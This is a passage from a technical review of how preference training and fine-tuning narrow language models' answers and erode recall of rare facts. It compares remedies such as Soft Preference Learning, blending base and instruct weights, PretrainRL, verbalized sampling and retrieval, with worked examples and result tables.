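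Their remedy uses a second model to judge whether each rejected reply is factually wrong. Pairs whose rejected reply is wrong get ordinary DPO training. The researchers reverse the preference in the other pairs and weight them by p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the share of pairs whose rejected reply is wrong. Suppose the rejected reply is wrong in two of five pairs. Under ordinary DPO, each pair pushes the model one unit toward the style of the reference answers, and those two also push it one unit toward the truth, for a total of five units toward the style and two toward the truth. With the reversal, the other three pairs each push the model two-thirds of a unit (0.4 ÷ 0.6) away from the style. This cancels the first two pairs' push toward the style and leaves their two units toward the truth. The cancellation holds only at the start of training, and it assumes that the difference in style is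 about the same in every pair.

Yamamoto and Kawahara first trained a model on text containing new information, then used preference training to help it retrieve that information. Ordinary DPO did not improve its accuracy on questions about long stories, but the modified version did. On AToKE, a test of facts that change over time, the model trained with the modified version scored 0.982 and gave the old or new fact according to the period in the question. These facts were newly taught, not naturally rare, but a rare fact that a model gives only some of the time could cause the same problem, because some of the model's rejected replies would be correct.

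Diverse preference optimization (Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) samples several answers to a prompt and trains the model to favour an unusual answer with a high reward over a common one with a low reward. This made invented characters and stories more varied. For facts, the method would work only if the reward model reliably scored true answers above false ones. If a rare but false birthday received a high reward because the sentence was well written, training could make that error more likely.

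More SFT data from people can also restore variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four small instruct models on answers to three social surveys. They divided the rate at which two answers from a model agreed by the rate for two answers from people. Before training, the median ratio was between 1.6 and 2.9 for three of the models, and with enough data it came close to 1 for all four. Matching human answers is a good target for a simulated survey, but on a question about the Great Wall it would mean repeating the myth as often as people do.

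### Changing the objective

The KL penalty in RLHF combines two quantities. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many answers. Cross-entropy is high when the new model gives answers that are improbable under the reference model. The KL divergence is cross-entropy minus entropy, so ordinary RLHF gives both the same weight, β. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, propose Soft Preference Learning, which gives them separate weights and maximises:

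> average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

Here α is the weight on entropy, not the typicality bias in the theory section. If α equals β, this is ordinary RLHF. With two possible answers, the best possible model has these odds:

> new odds = (reference odds)^(β ÷ α) × (raters' odds)^(1 ÷ α)

If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and 80% of raters prefer the first, a model trained with ordinary RLHF at β = 0.1 gives the first answer 99.9999% of the time. With α = 1, the model gives it 80% of the time.

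Suppose the reference model gives a popular falsehood a probability of 0.8 and a rare truth 0.2, and 60% of raters choose the falsehood. The table shows the best possible model for several values of α, with β fixed at 0.1. The last column is for a question about a familiar truth, where the truth starts at 0.8 and 60% of raters choose it.

| α | Rare truth: one answer | Rare truth: at least once in ten | Familiar truth: one answer |
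|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary RLHF) | 0.4% | 4% | 99.6% |
| 0.2 | 6.2% | 47% | 93.8% |
| 0.5 | 25.2% | 95% | 74.8% |
| 1 | 36.7% | 99% | 63.3% |

The falsehood remains the most likely answer in every row, so the method can restore coverage but not top-answer accuracy. It also makes the model less reliable on the familiar question.

Slocum and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and tested it on mathematics. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. With 128 tries, Soft Preference Learning did 10% better than ordinary DPO on the hardest school problems, and 4% better than DPO with a raised sampling temperature. Soft Preference Learning also reduced calibration error on TruthfulQA and MMLU without lowering accuracy. They did not test rare facts.

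The method has an advantage partly because it acts on whole answers, while sampling temperature acts on each token. At a temperature of 1.4, the DPO model's stories already contained many non-words. For single-token answers, the two approaches have the same effect in theory, so a user who wants more variety in very short answers may gain little from retraining.

Xiao and colleagues' remedy for preference collapse, called preference matching, sets the weight on entropy to 1 and removes the cross-entropy term. The best possible model then reproduces the raters' split exactly, which in the example above would be 60% for the falsehood and 40% for the truth. That is a reasonable goal for matters of taste but suits rare facts badly, because the reference model no longer influences the target. If raters can't tell a true birthday from a false one and split evenly, the model would learn to give each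 date half the time, even if the reference model had strongly favoured the true one.

*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) instead maximizes the variety of the model's answers while keeping their quality above a minimum. On factual questions, the benefit would again depend on whether the quality measure can detect false answers.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

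Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models give higher scores to confident answers, tried two corrections. In one, they retrained the reward model on answers with stated confidence scores, so that it rewarded high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. In the other, they kept the reward model but adjusted its scores during training, raising a confident answer's score if it was above the recent average and lowering it if it was below. Both methods reduced calibration error while keeping general performance close to that of ordinary RLHF.

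If a program can check the answer, the reward can score the stated confidence directly. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the reward subtracts the squared difference between that result and the model's stated confidence c. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average:

> p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c²

The average reward is highest, at p², when the model's stated confidence c equals p, the probability that its answer is correct. The model therefore does best by stating its true confidence, and it still earns more for answers that are more likely to be right. A model guessing a birthday would learn to report a confidence near zero. Such a reward can't restore a lost fact, but it can train the model to warn the user that an answer is a guess.

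### Keeping or restoring the base model's weights

InstructGPT's developers mixed pretraining text into RLHF, so each update trained the model to predict ordinary text as well as to earn a high reward. This gives the model more practice on common facts than on rare ones, because a small sample of pretraining text contains few of the obscure facts the model has learned.

Another approach is to move an instruct model's weights part of the way back to the base model's. In *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) took a weighted average of the two sets of weights, which requires no further training. They tried blends in steps of one-eighth for 18 models and tested them on 21 datasets, with solved examples in the prompt. The table shows the average score for four of the models. An AI judge also compared the models' chat replies with GPT-4's, and the last column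 shows the change in each model's win rate from the instruct model to the best blend.

| Model | Base | Instruct | Best blend | Instruct share of best blend | Change in chat win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 25% | −16.6 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 50% | −15.8 points |
| OLMo 2 7B | 55.7 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 50% | −10.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 62.5% | −0.9 points |

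For 17 of the 18 models, some blend of the base and instruct versions beat both. The gain over the better version was at most 2.5 points. İrsoy and colleagues chose the best blend using the same datasets on which they measured the gains, so the reported gains are probably slightly too high.

The datasets included TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which the models answered from memory, but not PopQA. Scores on those two depended on how many words a reply shared with the correct answer, so a wordy reply lost points even if it was right. A blend could therefore score higher by answering more briefly, without recalling any more facts. A better test of recall would be to blend the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 27B and repeat Khalil and Mourad's questions about areas. If an even blend recovered most of the accuracy the tuned version lost, users could have much of the base model's knowledge in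 a model that still follows instructions.

*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores only selected layers of a post-trained model to their pretrained values. In three model families, the restored models gave more varied answers and had higher coverage than the ordinary post-trained models on questions with many correct answers, and most of their answers remained correct. Restoring the same number of the earliest or latest layers worked less well. A question with one obscure answer would be a harder test, because the restored layers would have to bring back that particular answer.

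### Changing pretraining

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) try to prevent the loss of variety by putting a short description before each pretraining document, listing details such as its topic, its field and the people in it. During SFT, the model sees similar descriptions before the example answers but isn't trained to predict them. When a user asks a question, the model first writes a description and then an answer that fits it. The researchers intend SFT to change how the model answers while leaving the range of subjects it chooses from mostly intact.

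On a story-writing test, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85% of the gap in variety between ordinary SFT and the base model. The method also kept answers more varied on three other sets of open-ended prompts. None of these tests measured factual recall. Choosing among topics helps with stories, but when a question asks for someone's birthday, the topic is fixed and the model still has to find the one correct date. The experiments covered only SFT, so the effect of later preference training is unknown.

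Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) target rare facts directly in *PretrainRL*. They take a base model and a list of known facts, and search for the false answers with the highest probability under the model. They then use DPO to train the model to prefer the truth to these falsehoods. At the same time, they train it to predict the true statement as ordinary text, because DPO alone can lower the probability of the falsehood without raising that of the truth.

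The table compares the full method with each part on its own. The hit ratio is the share of questions for which the right answer is among the model's most probable answers. It resembles coverage but doesn't use random samples. The second test also uses facts from Wikidata. All figures are percentages.

| | PopQA: accuracy | PopQA: hit ratio | Wikidata: accuracy | Wikidata: hit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
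| Qwen3 8B, base | 16.3 | 37.1 | 24.0 | 70.4 |
| DPO only | 13.1 | 22.2 | 38.5 | 49.5 |
| Text only | 38.5 | 69.2 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| PretrainRL | 48.6 | 74.9 | 47.6 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 23.7 | 48.7 | 27.6 | 74.1 |
| DPO only | 15.7 | 26.0 | 54.4 | 62.5 |
| Text only | 13.4 | 33.2 | 53.2 | 89.4 |
| PretrainRL | 50.2 | 51.4 | 64.7 | 80.8 |

PretrainRL at least doubled PopQA accuracy in both models. If the training list included the tested facts, as the method's purpose suggests, this is stronger evidence that the method can teach a chosen set of facts than that it improves recall of other facts. The gains are also uneven. Text training alone more than doubled Qwen's PopQA accuracy but cut Llama's by ten points, and PretrainRL barely raised Llama's hit ratio.

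DPO alone lowered the hit ratio on both tests in both models, even though every preferred answer was true. On the Wikidata test, accuracy rose: the models ranked the true answer first on more questions, but on others it dropped out of their likely answers. On PopQA, accuracy fell too. Yang and colleagues found that DPO on PopQA facts slightly raised accuracy, but they started from finished chat models. The DPO-only runs started from base models without SFT, which is unusual, so the size of the losses may not be the same in ordinary training.

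### Asking the finished model for several answers

Users who can't retrain a commercial model can still change the prompt. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the prompt asks for several answers with a probability for each. They reason that a heavily sharpened model gives its most typical reply to any request. That reply is one stock joke if the prompt asks for a joke about coffee, but a varied list if it asks for five jokes with probabilities.

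In creative writing, verbalized sampling made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one answer at a time. Zhang and colleagues also had the Tülu 3 70B checkpoints continue poems. With ordinary requests, the variety score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed around 30% after each stage. After DPO, verbalized sampling kept 66.8% of the base model's variety, compared with 23.8% for ordinary requests.

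Two other experiments come closer to testing factual recall. One collected 100 answers to each of 40 questions that have at least 20 correct answers, such as "Name a US state". The other collected five answers to each of 300 SimpleQA questions, which have one correct answer each. The table gives averages across the models.

| Prompt | Many right answers: share found | Many right answers: precision | SimpleQA: top answer right | SimpleQA: any of five right |
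|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 10% | 100% | 31.0% | 43.0% |
| One answer, after reasoning | 8% | 100% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Plain list | 64% | 96% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| Verbalized sampling | 67% | 96% | 32.9% | 44.8% |
| Verbalized sampling, after reasoning | 68% | 96% | 34.8% | 48.5% |

On the questions with many right answers, most of the gain came from asking for a list, and the stated probabilities added only three points. On SimpleQA, verbalized sampling did not reduce accuracy, but it recovered few missing answers. The share of questions with a correct answer among the five rose by 1.8 points, less than it rose when the model reasoned before giving one answer. Results varied by model, with the share rising from 25.6% to 38.3% for Claude 4 Sonnet and falling from 60.3% to 49.8% for Qwen3-235B. Zhang and colleagues didn't sort the questions by popularity, so the effect on the rarest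 facts could differ from these averages.

The probabilities a model states may still put rare answers at a disadvantage. When asked to name US states, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities that closely followed how often each state's name appears in a large collection of web pages. A user who sampled from those probabilities would get a more realistic mixture than if the model always answered California and Texas, but would still rarely see the states that those pages seldom mention.

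### Can prompting restore lost variety?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", which seems to contradict the results for verbalized sampling. But the only prompt change they tested stopped the Olmo 3 Think models from writing out their reasoning. They still asked for one answer at a time, so they can't rule out that asking for several would restore some of the variety.

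The two studies also measured different kinds of variety. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 independent answers, so the model could not see what it had already said. In verbalized sampling, the model writes several answers in one reply and can avoid repeating itself. Its lists can therefore be varied even if the answers it gives one at a time are as similar as before. Model size may matter too. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones, and the Olmo 3 models had only 7 billion parameters.

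When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to roll a die, it mostly gave the same number. With verbalized sampling, the six numbers came up almost equally often. The model had learned that a die's six sides are equally likely, but its answers to separate requests didn't reflect this. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) also traces the problem in simulated survey answers to separate requests. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models predicted the spread of people's responses better when asked to describe it than when researchers questioned them repeatedly and pooled the answers.

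Other tests suggest limits to what prompting can recover. Springer and colleagues compared stories from base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. Asking an instruct model for several stories in one conversation made them more varied, but they were still much less varied than the base model's. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little benefit from asking for probabilities along with every possible answer. With up to 50 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 89.8% of the correct answers when asked only for answers and 84.3% when also asked for probabilities. Llama 8B covered 88.6% without probabilities and 89.8% with them.

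Verbalized sampling can also fail in very small models. In *Sample What You Say* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model had to produce answers in specified proportions. Verbalized sampling reduced the model's error by at most 12%. With the published prompt, the model produced lists in which every probability was zero on 46 of 100 tasks.

Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion is therefore too broad, but so is the claim that prompting restores the base model's diversity. A prompt can bring out answers that the model can still produce but rarely does. That is often enough for jokes, dice and lists of states, where the model has learned many valid answers. But a user asking for a rare fact needs one particular answer. If training has made Kalai's birthday very hard to recall, a request for five dates may produce five plausible but wrong dates. The small gain on SimpleQA suggests that this happens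 often.

### Using a base model or looking it up

If the base weights are available, a user can avoid post-training by giving the base model an unfinished sentence to complete. This worked well in Khalil and Mourad's competition system. It takes more effort, because a base model won't reliably follow instructions, answer questions or decline those it can't answer correctly. Developers of the leading commercial models rarely offer access to their base versions.

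Retrieval supplies the model with documents, so the answer doesn't have to come from memory. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues found that retrieval helped most with little-known subjects. On popular subjects it sometimes did harm, because a misleading passage could cause an error on a question the model would otherwise have answered correctly. They therefore proposed using retrieval only for less popular subjects. The confidence threshold that Xie and colleagues tested is another way to decide when to search.

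### The price of more variety

More varied answers can include more wrong ones. In the experiment with US states and similar questions, precision fell only from 100% to 96%, because those questions have many right answers. A list of five different birthdays for one person, however, contains at least four false ones. On SimpleQA, verbalized sampling put the right answer somewhere in the list for 44.8% of questions but ranked it first for only 32.9%. For the roughly 12% of questions where the right answer was listed but not ranked first, a user would have to check the candidates to benefit. In creative writing, asking for more candidates at once raised variety and lowered quality.

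Retrieval has a different weakness because rare facts are also scarce in the documents it searches. Suppose a system finds the right passage for 95% of famous subjects and 50% of obscure ones, and the model reads it correctly 90% of the time. If the model answers only from these passages, its accuracy will be about 86% on the famous subjects and 45% on the obscure ones. That may be far better than it does from memory, but it still leaves a large gap between famous and obscure subjects.

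The search method can widen the gap. Sciavolino and colleagues found in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021) that embedding-based search often did worse than keyword search on rare names. Keywords don't help when an obscure subject shares its name with a famous one. A search for the author of *Choke* will probably return pages about Chuck Palahniuk's novel first, and a model that relies on those pages will make the same mistake GPT-4 made from memory.
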